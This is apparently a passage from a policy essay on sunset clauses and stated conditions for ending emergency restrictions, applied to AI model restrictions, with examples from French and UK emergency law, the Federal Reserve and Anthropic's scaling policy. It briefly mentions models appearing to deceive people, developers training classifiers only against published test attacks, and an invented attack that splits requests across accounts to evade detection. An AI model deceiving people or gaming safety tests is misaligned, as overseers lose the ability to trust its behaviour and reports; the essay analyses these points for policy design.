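MPs approved the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. The debates were short, and MPs could only accept or reject the whole set, so an MP who objected to one power could reject it only by voting against them all. A larger problem was that ministers had imposed the lockdowns under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, so a vote against the powers would not have let people leave home. The temporary powers ended on time in March 2022, apart from a few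 that ministers extended.

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. Under a 1955 law, the government can declare one for only 12 days, and parliament must pass a statute with a fixed end date to extend it. Parliament passed six extensions, the first by 551 votes to 6 in the National Assembly, and the emergency lasted until 1 November 2017.

Two days before France's state of emergency ended, a new law put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could now search homes, confine suspects to a town, close places of worship and set up security zones without a state of emergency, though a judge had to approve each search beforehand. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. France would still count as a success if judged only by whether its emergency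 ended on time.

### What research has found

Scholars have assessed sunset clauses by whether they lead to repeal, to amendment or to better debate, and the answers differ.

Legislatures rarely repeal emergency powers that the government still wants. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was due to expire after six months, but its successors lasted until permanent law replaced them in 2001. In 2005 Australia's parliament gave police the power to use control orders (restrictions on people whom no court has convicted) for ten years, and it has since extended that power repeatedly. In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams concluded that such clauses had seldom produced the rigorous reassessment that was supposed to justify them. Australia's parliament did repeal its intelligence agency's power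 to detain people for questioning in 2020, but the agency had never used it, and an independent monitor had recommended the repeal. The monitor's review probably mattered at least as much as the expiry date.

Sunset clauses more often lead to amendment than to abolition. Congress ended bulk collection when it faced the 2015 deadline, and France's parliament added a requirement for a judge's approval when it replaced the emergency powers. In both cases, legislators who couldn't have abolished a power were able to narrow it because the government needed their votes by a certain day. A scandal or a court ruling can have the same effect, and Snowden's disclosures were part of the reason for the 2015 change.

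Findings on how sunset clauses affect debate are the most divided. Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that expiry dates suit laws on new technology, since legislators can try a rule and learn from it. That works only if they plan the evaluation at the start, and in practice they often add the date to settle a political dispute. Antonios Kouroutakis traces the history of temporary laws in Britain in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) and defends them as a way for parliament to keep control of the executive. In their joint paper *Snoozing Democracy* (2016), the two are warier of expiry dates in emergencies, where they can let legislators put off the hard argument.

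An expiry date can add to the ratchet effect it is meant to prevent, by increasing the number of emergency powers that become permanent. Suppose a parliament would accept 40% of proposed emergency powers if they were permanent from the start, but 90% if they had an expiry date. If it later makes 80% of the temporary powers permanent, 72% of the proposals become permanent law instead of 40%. The true figures are unknown, though Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring PATRIOT Act provisions permanent at the first opportunity.

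Comparative research on COVID-19 provides limited evidence on sunset clauses. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg's *The Bound Executive* (2021) compared pandemic powers in more than a hundred countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained many leaders. This is evidence for checks in general, but the effect of expiry dates would be difficult to isolate because legislators tend to put them on the powers they distrust most, which would attract more scrutiny anyway.

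### Ackerman's escalator

One remedy for routine renewal is to require larger legislative majorities the longer an emergency lasts. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed such a "supermajoritarian escalator" in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

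Real votes give some idea of what Ackerman's escalator would stop. The last column shows the highest step each vote would have passed.

| Vote | For and against | Share of votes cast | Highest step passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, first extension, 2015 | 551–6 | 99% | 80% |
| UK Coronavirus Act, September 2020 | 330–24 | 93% | 80% |
| UK Coronavirus Act, March 2021 | 484–76 | 86% | 80% |
| US House, Section 702, 45 days, 2026 | 261–111 | 70% | 70% |
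| US House, Section 702, three years, 2026 | 235–191 | 55% | Simple majority |

The escalator would not have changed the outcome of the first three votes, and would have had the most effect where the legislature was already divided. The result also depends on who is counted, since 330 votes is only 51% of the Commons' 650 seats.

One objection is that a minority could end a power the country still needs. At the top step, 21 members out of 100 can do it. They might sincerely doubt the threat, but they could also demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes, as the House hardliners did with the digital currency, and it would take far fewer members to do this under the escalator. Ackerman replies that a government has a reason to use its powers with restraint if it knows it will need its opponents' votes in six months. The government could also seek ordinary legislation, by a simple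 majority, for anything it needs in the long term, but France made its emergency powers permanent through such legislation.

Governments may also avoid a strict rule by using a different power. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency expires after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60%. When COVID-19 arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under another law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time. It lasted just over two years without any such vote.

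For AI, the escalator rests on the assumption that an emergency restriction becomes less justified over time. This is plausible for a restriction on hacking ability, which rivals often match within months, but not for one on help with making a pandemic virus. A regulator could instead demand more evidence at each renewal. For example, a reported jailbreak might justify the first month, but a second month would require the regulator's own tests, and a third would require an outside body to confirm the results.

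### Expiry and review in AI rules

Most existing and proposed rules on AI continue if nobody acts.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main rules | They continue | The EU's legislators |
| EU AI Act, the Commission's power to update thresholds | It extends itself for five years | Parliament or Council, by objecting in time |
| Proposed US ban on superintelligence | It continues | Congress |
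| Proposed US pause on advanced AI | It continues | A new agency, by completing its rules |
| Proposed US moratorium on AI data centres | It continues | Congress, by passing further laws |
| US export order of June 2026 | It would have continued | The Commerce Secretary |

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on review clauses. The European Commission has to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and it has to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. At Moonshot's recent pace of a major model every six months, eight generations could pass between two full evaluations. The Act allows earlier review of individual models. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, provided the developer has new and detailed reasons.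 The Commission has to take the request into account but can refuse it.

In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill has not passed, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders plans to revive it in January.

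The condition for ending the pause is easy to observe, but the sponsors' summary includes no deadline for the agency. The health department's pause in gain-of-function research had a similar condition and lasted just over three years, even though the department already existed. A new cabinet department would have to hire its staff first.

A permanent ban makes sense for a danger that won't fade. Developers could prepare for an expiry date, and people who fear that superintelligence could end humanity have no reason to think it will be safer in 2030. But without an expiry date, a mistake in the definition would last until Congress corrected it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the Sanders bill also bans possessing or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. The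 sponsors say in their press release that current models can do this. If so, the permanent part of the bill would cover models that people already use.

Under Sanders' earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the moratorium on construction would continue until Congress ended it, whereas a sunset clause would end it by default. Congress would first have to pass laws on safety approval, job losses, electricity bills, the climate, local consent and union labour. Even then, the moratorium would remain in force unless one of those laws expressly ended it. The energy secretary would report every quarter, but the reports would not trigger a vote. As a single senator's bill, it is as much a statement of priorities as a draft law.

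Export orders can have end dates too. The Commerce Department has a class of temporary controls for technology that it wants to restrict before it has worked out a permanent rule. Each control lasts a year. The department can extend it twice, by a year each time, if it has proposed the control to its international partners. Further extensions are allowed only if the head of its export bureau finds that national security or foreign policy requires them. In January 2020 the department placed a temporary control of this kind on AI software that analyses satellite images. A year is too long for a suspension like that of Fable 5, but a letter that imposes a licence requirement could still include the date on which the requirement lapses.

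### Choosing an interval

Reviewing a restriction more often takes more of officials' time but shortens the period users spend under it after the reason for it has gone. Suppose each review costs R, an unnecessary restriction costs c a month, and the reason for the restriction lasts D months on average. With a review every T months, there are roughly D/T reviews before the reason is gone, and the restriction then lasts another T/2 months on average. The total cost is about RD/T + cT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2RD/c).

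Suppose each review imposes a burden of 5 units, an unnecessary restriction imposes 4 units a month, and the reason for the restriction lasts 10 months. The best interval between reviews is then √25, or 5 months, for a total burden of 20. Monthly reviews would bring the total to about 52, and yearly reviews to about 28. Because the best interval grows with the square root of how long the reason lasts, misjudging that duration changes the interval fairly little. If the reason lasted 20 months instead of 10, the best interval would rise only to about 7 months.

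These inputs are invented, but they are similar in scale to the four to seven months that open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. An interval of three to six months would therefore suit many restrictions on hacking ability, while four years would be too long for any of them. The reason for a restriction on biology may last much longer, although its safeguards can improve just as quickly.

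A first order should have a shorter time limit, because officials know least when they issue it. Emergency law sets initial limits of 12 days in France and 21 in South Africa, and the American reform bills propose 30. None of these would have made much difference to Fable 5, which was available again after 18 days. They would matter more if the company had fewer lawyers or the government had less interest in settling.

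Very short renewals also have drawbacks. In April 2026, ten days of bargaining over Section 702 produced no agreement. Gathering and reviewing evidence takes time too. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report appeared more than three months after the report's cutoff date. If renewing a three-month order depends on an outside assessment, the assessors would have to start in the first week.

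The statute that allows officials to issue such orders should last longer than the orders themselves, which could lapse within months. If the statute also expired every few months, a deadlocked legislature could leave the government unable to respond to a dangerous model. A term of several years, with an independent review before each renewal, would leave time to see how officials had used the power.

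An expiring order can also fall back to the next milder restriction instead of open access, for instance from a named list of organisations to any vetted organisation. Suppose the milder restriction does 1 unit of harm to users a week instead of 2, and still prevents 36 of the 40 units of damage. If officials miss the deadline, the expected harm under the fallback is 1 plus 4 times the probability that the threat is real, compared with 2 if the old restriction stays. The fallback is then the better default whenever the threat is less than 25% likely to be real. Removing the whole restriction would be better than keeping it only if that probability were below 5%.

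## Should the conditions for relaxation be stated in advance?

A sunset clause specifies when a restriction ends if nobody acts, but not what the developer needs to fix. When officials impose a restriction, they can also announce what would lead them to lift it. Italy published such conditions for ChatGPT in 2023, while the United States published none for Fable 5 in 2026.

### Reasons for stating them

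A stated condition gives the restricted developer a reason to fix the problem:

1. A developer will work harder on a fix if the fix will end the restriction.
2. It can respond to this reward only if it knows which fix officials will accept.
3. So officials will get the fix sooner if they state the condition.

The June 2026 controls support the second premise, because Anthropic couldn't tell whether officials cared more about a jailbreak or about who owned its partner companies. But the argument only justifies telling the developer the conditions, which officials can do in private. It also doesn't apply when the developer can't remove the danger, for instance because hospitals haven't yet fixed their software.

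The case for telling everyone else begins with the people who depend on the model:

1. Customers and investors commit money months before they see a return.
2. They commit less if they can't estimate when access will come back.
3. A public condition lets them estimate this from facts they can follow themselves.

Suppose a software firm loses $10,000 a month while it waits for a restricted model, and could switch to a rival model for $40,000. It should wait only if it expects access within four months. The third premise fails if officials publish the condition but not progress towards it. On 2 June 2026, for example, customers could not tell from Anthropic's call for highly robust safeguards that a general release was a week away.

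A public condition also helps to expose a restriction that has outlived its reason:

1. The reason for a restriction can disappear without any announcement.
2. Officials risk blame if they lift a restriction, and very little if they leave it alone.
3. If the condition is public, outsiders can show that the developer has met it and demand an explanation.

This is the strongest argument for publication, because it works even if officials never intended to keep their word. But outsiders must be able to observe the condition, and a badly chosen one can hide the change instead. If a government promises to lift a restriction once a developer improves its classifier, and a rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the condition may remain unmet long after the restriction has stopped achieving much.

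The last argument is that a promise can bind a later decision-maker who would be tempted to break it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this temptation in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They called the problem time inconsistency: the best policy to announce may no longer be the best policy to carry out when the time comes. One of their examples is the patent. A government wants inventors to expect patents, because otherwise they would invent less. But once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it. If officials decided afresh each time, they would refuse the patent, and inventors who foresaw this would stop inventing. The same reasoning applies to safeguards:

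1. Before a developer builds an expensive safeguard, officials gain by promising to relax the restriction in return.
2. Once the safeguard exists, officials gain by keeping the restriction anyway, since they have the extra protection and avoid blame if something goes wrong.
3. A developer that foresees this won't build the safeguard.
4. So officials will get the safeguard only if they can make a promise that they would find hard to break.

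Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $30 million and relaxing the restrictions is worth $50 million to it. The developer will build the safeguard only if it thinks officials are more than 60% likely to keep their promise to relax them. This is a sound reason to commit in advance, but publishing the conditions is a fairly weak form of commitment. A statute that lets the developer go to court is much stronger. Even without a statute, officials who expect to bargain with other developers later have some reason to keep their word.

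### Objections

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now call it, leads to an objection about gaming:

1. A condition has to use something measurable that stands in for the danger.
2. The developer gains by improving the measurement, whether or not the danger falls.
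3. Improving only the measurement is often cheaper.
4. So the measurement will come to overstate how much safer the model is.

Goodhart's law is a reason to hide the test questions, as schools do, rather than the pass mark. Suppose attackers use 100 techniques equally often, each of which succeeds 2% of the time, and the government publishes the 20 that its testers will use. A developer that trains its classifier against only those 20 would block every test attack, while real attackers would still succeed 1.6% of the time. If the government instead published the pass mark and only 10 of the 20 techniques, the testers would succeed 1% of the time overall, and the difference between the published techniques (0%) and the secret ones (2%) would reveal that the developer had trained for the test.

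A second problem is that officials may prepare for the wrong threat:

1. Officials write a condition with known threats in mind.
2. A new kind of AI misuse can appear within months.
3. So a developer may meet the condition while a different danger is growing.

This is true, but officials who state no condition haven't foreseen the new threat either. Their advantage is the freedom to respond to it. Officials who do state a condition can keep that freedom by adding an exception for new evidence, as long as they have to explain what is new.

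Some people worry more about what attackers would learn:

1. An attacker who knows a limit can stay just inside it.
2. A published condition reveals where the limits are.
3. So publication helps attackers.

Attackers can adapt to rules they know about, which is a good argument for keeping detection rules secret. If a developer announced that it reviews any account that searches for more than 50 flaws a day, attackers would search for 49. But an attacker can do very little with the knowledge that a restriction will end once fewer than 0.5% of test attacks succeed. The argument also applies to conditions that depend on attackers' own conduct. If a government promised to relax a restriction after six months without a detected attack, a patient group could hold off its attacks for six months.

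A binding condition can also force officials to relax at a bad moment:

1. A binding condition will sometimes make officials lift a restriction that they want to keep.
2. Officials will sometimes be right to want to keep it.
3. So a binding condition will sometimes do harm.

Whether conditions should bind depends on how often officials would be right to keep a restriction after the developer has met the condition. In the earlier examples, the restriction causes a loss of 2 units a week and a real threat causes a loss of 40. Suppose that in ten cases the developer meets the condition but officials would rather keep the restriction. If they are wrong, they keep it for 20 unnecessary weeks, a loss of 40. If they are right and the rule overrides them, reimposing the restriction takes three weeks, a net loss of 114 (38 a week). A binding rule does less harm than letting officials decide if they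 would be right in two of the ten cases (228 against 320), but more if they would be right in three (342 against 280).

The final objection is that stated conditions may not bind anyone:

1. Anyone who can rewrite a condition can escape it.
2. Developers can rewrite their own policies, and governments can usually change their own orders.
3. So a stated condition gives no real assurance.

The conclusion is too strong, because an authority that rewrites a public promise has to do so where everyone who relied on it can see. Looking at actual promises is the best way to judge how much protection this gives.

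### The Federal Reserve's thresholds

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its main interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 as an emergency measure. Ending the measure meant raising rates, so borrowers wanted it to continue, whereas most users of a restricted AI model want the restriction to end.

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee at first promised low rates for "some time" or "an extended period". In August 2011 it gave a date, mid-2013, which it later moved to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and the public's long-term inflation expectations remained stable (Federal Reserve, 2012). The committee would also consider other information, such as financial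 conditions.

Ben Bernanke, the bank's chairman, made the planning argument at his press conference that day. He said, in remarks reproduced on the blog EconomicGreenfield (2012), that if the economy turned out stronger or weaker than expected, the public could now adjust its own forecast of when rates would rise. Under the old approach, it had to wait for the committee to announce a new date.

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* record that a few participants preferred to describe the conditions in words rather than numbers. They feared that people would mistake the numbers for the committee's long-run goals. A few also warned that people might interpret the numbers as triggers for an immediate rate increase.

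Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, addressed the second fear in February 2013, when she called the figures "thresholds for possible action, not triggers". A trigger would have required the committee to raise rates when unemployment fell to 6.5%, whereas the threshold only ruled out raising them sooner, as long as inflation stayed under control.

Femia, Friedman and Sack (2013), in *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*, studied how this guidance affected expectations, using the New York Fed's regular survey of primary dealers, the large financial firms that trade directly with the bank. After the committee gave its first date, dealers' average estimate of the probability that rates would stay near zero until at least the second half of 2013 rose from 18% to 78%.

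Gloomier views of the economy alone do not explain this, because dealers also came to believe that the committee would tolerate a stronger recovery before acting. The survey also asked how low unemployment would have to fall before the committee raised rates, for a given level of inflation. With inflation at 2%, the dealers' answer was 7.5% in September 2011. It fell each time the committee moved the date, reaching about 6.5% by the autumn of 2012.

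By the time the committee published its threshold of 6.5%, dealers already expected roughly that figure. Femia and colleagues found that the numbers conveyed no further change of policy, though they may have made expectations firmer. All three researchers had worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in the result. In the New York Fed's survey of January 2013, several dealers found the thresholds helpful and several others wanted more clarity about what they implied. The evidence that stated guidance changes expectations is fairly strong, but most of it concerns dates rather than conditions.

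Unemployment then fell faster than the committee had expected. In December 2013 Bernanke said that rates would probably stay near zero "well past" the point where unemployment fell below 6.5%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013). In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the committee removed the 6.5% figure. The Federal Reserve (2014) said that its intentions had not changed.

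Yellen, by then the chair, defended both the threshold and its removal. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), she said the threshold had been useful while unemployment was far above it, when it was easy to agree that rates should stay low. As unemployment approached 6.5%, people wanted to know what the committee would do next, and the committee could not express that as a single number. The committee had never thought that the unemployment rate fully described the labour market.

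According to Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*, all members agreed that the old thresholds should be replaced, but Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the replacement. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the numerical thresholds had been highly effective and that vaguer language created uncertainty, which would slow the economy. He wanted the Fed to promise low rates at least until unemployment fell below 5.5%, with an explicit exception for risks to financial stability.

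Unemployment fell below 6.5% in April 2014, but the Federal Reserve did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%. If 6.5% had been a trigger, it would have raised them about 20 months earlier, while inflation was well below its goal. Because 6.5% was only a threshold, the Federal Reserve was free to wait, and it avoided the forced mistake that opponents of fixed conditions fear.

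The episode also shows that a measure can become misleading even when no one manipulates it. Part of the fall in unemployment came from people who had stopped looking for work, so the figure made the labour market look healthier than it was. The episode is much weaker evidence on time inconsistency, because the committee kept its promise not to raise rates early but had little temptation to break it while inflation was so low.

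Officials who restrict AI can't simply copy the Federal Reserve's threshold, which assured borrowers that rates would not rise too soon. A similar promise that a restriction won't end too soon would reassure people who fear the model, but it would offer the developer and its users only a minimum wait. To give the developer an incentive to fix the problem, officials have to promise something about what happens after it meets the condition.

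Bernanke also explained why the committee gave numbers for interest rates but only a description for its other emergency measure, buying bonds. Economists understood the effects of interest rates well, while the committee was still learning what bond purchases did. Restrictions on AI are more like the bond purchases, which is a reason to expect officials will need to revise any numbers they publish.

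### Commitments meant to be revised

Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 helped to develop the idea behind the if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks, accepts from the start that they will need revision. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he says a developer should delay a model if the required protections aren't ready. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

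In his main example, the capability is advising an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The attacker might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The developer should not release a model with this ability, or even store it, until it can reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting such help and make theft of the weights by terrorists highly unlikely. A pause under this rule ends when both protections are ready, so the criterion for relaxing it is set in advance.

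People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because those who expect no danger expect the rule to require little beyond testing. Developers can also use it to plan which protections they will need and when. Karnofsky concedes the objection about unforeseen threats but points out that protections such as better security for weights would help against many threats. He doubts that voluntary commitments alone will hold when large profits are at stake, and thinks regulation will eventually have to support them.

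*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares early commitments to the first version of a software product. A company should publish a rough rule, find its faults by using it, and revise it, because developing rules as rigorous as those for nuclear power could take decades. Critics should therefore pay less attention to gaps in the first version than to how often the company revises it and whether the revisions resolve the open questions.

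One advantage of writing conditions early is that they are set before people get used to each new capability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI systems appeared to deceive people. Models have since done so, and the essay says companies should act as if they had made that commitment. This example is easy to pick with hindsight, and people in 2020 would surely have written other conditions that now look foolish, but it is a fair reminder that unwritten conditions are easy to forget.

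Allowing companies to revise their conditions lets them respond to threats they did not foresee, but makes it harder for them to commit credibly. A company may revise a condition because it has learned something about the danger, or because the condition is about to become burdensome. Karnofsky suggests writing some exceptions down in advance, such as a right to stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is about to build a more capable model. Outsiders can then at least check whether the stated circumstances have arisen.

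### How Anthropic rewrote its commitments

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards, according to the change log in the latest Anthropic policy. By Karnofsky's test of frequent revision, it did very well. The effect of the changes on the company's earlier promises was more mixed:

| Date | Change | Effect on the commitment |
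|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two | More exact |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Removed the commitment to halt development if safeguards fell behind | Much weaker |
| April 2026 | Defined a doubling of AI progress by what AI can do, not by how productive researchers are | More exact, and probably harder to reach |

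Anthropic had dropped another promise with less notice. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic also noted that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, although that policy lacked the detailed early-warning tests originally promised. The company's web page of changes didn't mention the dropped commitment. A marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did, but people will learn of such a change to a public promise only if somebody compares the versions.

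Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) explains the policy's largest rewrite. It credits the old policy with making the company build better classifiers and encouraging other developers to adopt similar rules, but says the capability thresholds proved much more ambiguous than the company expected. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials hadn't settled the matter either.

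Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act too, but the results were ambiguous and persuaded few of them. It also concluded that one company alone might find it impossible to achieve the protections for more dangerous models. It could have defined those protections to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It replaced the firm commitments with public goals and promised to grade its own progress. It also argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, as Shapero reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026).

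The reasons are plausible, and admitting that a promise is impossible to keep is better than quietly redefining it. But the theory of time inconsistency would also predict this sequence. Anthropic kept the commitment at ASL-3, where by its own account the burden of compliance was reasonable, and dropped it before reaching the levels where compliance might have required it to stop. Unlike the exception for rivals in its 2024 policy, the rewrite didn't require Anthropic to find that any rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

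The new goals are easier to meet and less binding. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the company had achieved two of them by April 2026. It had launched some ambitious research projects on security and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but neither would stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, argued for the rewrite. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. His change of mind carries some weight because he helped develop the idea, although he is no longer disinterested. The experience with ambiguous thresholds mainly shows that nobody can reliably measure whether a model has crossed a given level of danger. A condition about safeguards, such as 600 failed attacks,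 is much easier to check.

Anthropic continued to show restraint after dropping its commitment to halt. It was holding back its Mythos-class models when it made the change, and it delayed the training of a new model in November. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. But outsiders could no longer tell beforehand when it ought to pause, or object if it didn't.

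Anthropic's history supports the argument about incentives, since the company built its classifiers partly to comply with its own rule, and the argument about visibility, since critics could quote the promises it abandoned. But it gives very little support to the idea that a developer can bind itself with a document it is free to rewrite. Exceptions written in advance don't help if they are too generous. Tech Trenches calls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept".

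### Four designs between silence and a fixed trigger

Officials have several options between stating nothing and promising to relax restrictions automatically. They could publish the criteria but keep the exact thresholds confidential. They could promise to relax restrictions once the developer meets a public condition, unless they publish reasons not to. They could announce conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, as the Federal Reserve did. Or they could set a review date without specifying the test in advance, so that they can consider any evidence.

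An invented case shows how these designs differ. A government allows only vetted organisations to use a hosted model to write exploits. Its condition for extending this access to all identified users is that testers fail to get past the safeguards in 600 varied attempts. On 3 March, criminals begin using a new method, dividing a break-in among hundreds of accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. On 10 March, the testers finish the 600 attempts. All have failed, but none used the new method.

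Officials think there is a 20% chance that the new method works on this model, and a test will settle the question by 31 March. The weekly losses are still 2 and 40 units, so the break-even probability is still 5%. Because 20% is above that, officials should keep the restriction until they have the result, and lift it if the method fails.

| Design | What officials do | Loss if the method fails | Loss if it works | Expected loss |
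|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential threshold | Lift the restriction on 10 March | 0 | 120 | 24 |
| Presumption of relaxation | Publish reasons and keep the restriction until 31 March | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Necessary conditions only | Keep the restriction and decide after 26 weeks | 52 | 6 | 42.8 |
| Review on 2 June | Keep the restriction until the review | 24 | 6 | 20.4 |

The losses start on 10 March. If the method works, the table includes only losses up to 31 March, because after that date officials would restrict access under every design.

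Keeping the threshold secret makes the test harder to game, but it doesn't help with a new threat. The table assumes that officials gave the threshold to an auditor beforehand and have to follow it, so they relax the restriction at the wrong time. If no auditor holds the threshold, officials can quietly raise it. That would be right in this case, but outsiders couldn't tell whether officials did it because of the new attack or because they didn't want to lift the restriction.

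Under the presumption, officials have to explain that a new method has appeared, that the 600 attempts didn't cover it, and that they will have a result by 31 March. If the result is clean, their reason no longer applies and the restriction ends. This design does best in the table only because the duty to give reasons makes officials act promptly. If they could repeat the same reasons for six months, it would do as badly as the necessary conditions.

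The presumption therefore needs limits on what counts as a reason to refuse. Officials should have to cite evidence that the original condition didn't take into account, and each refusal should expire after about a month. A second refusal should require new test results. If some of the evidence is secret, an outside reviewer with clearance could read it and publish a conclusion. When a developer restricts its own model, an outsider such as an embedded evaluator would also need the right to say publicly that the developer's reasons were inadequate.

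If the stated conditions are only necessary, the restriction stays in place for the three weeks when it should, and possibly for much longer. Officials have no duty to test the new method or announce a decision, and a developer that has paid for a better classifier may get nothing in return. If officials did decide on 31 March, this design would work as well as the presumption.

The result of a fixed review depends heavily on its date. If the review is on 2 June, officials have all the evidence they need but keep the restriction for nine weeks after the test ends. If it were on 12 March, they would have to decide after nine days, before the test could produce any useful evidence. A review date is most useful as a fallback when nobody has met the conditions for lifting a restriction, because it makes officials consider whether those conditions still make sense.

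A fixed trigger is sometimes better than any of these. If the chance that the new method works were only 3%, lifting the restriction on 10 March would have an expected loss of 3.6, compared with 6 for waiting under the presumption. The presumption also relies on being able to restrict the model again. If the decision were whether to publish the model's weights, officials who relaxed on 10 March could not reverse the mistake on 31 March, and the damage would continue at 40 a week. It would then be safer to promise conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, even though the developer would have a weaker incentive to meet them.
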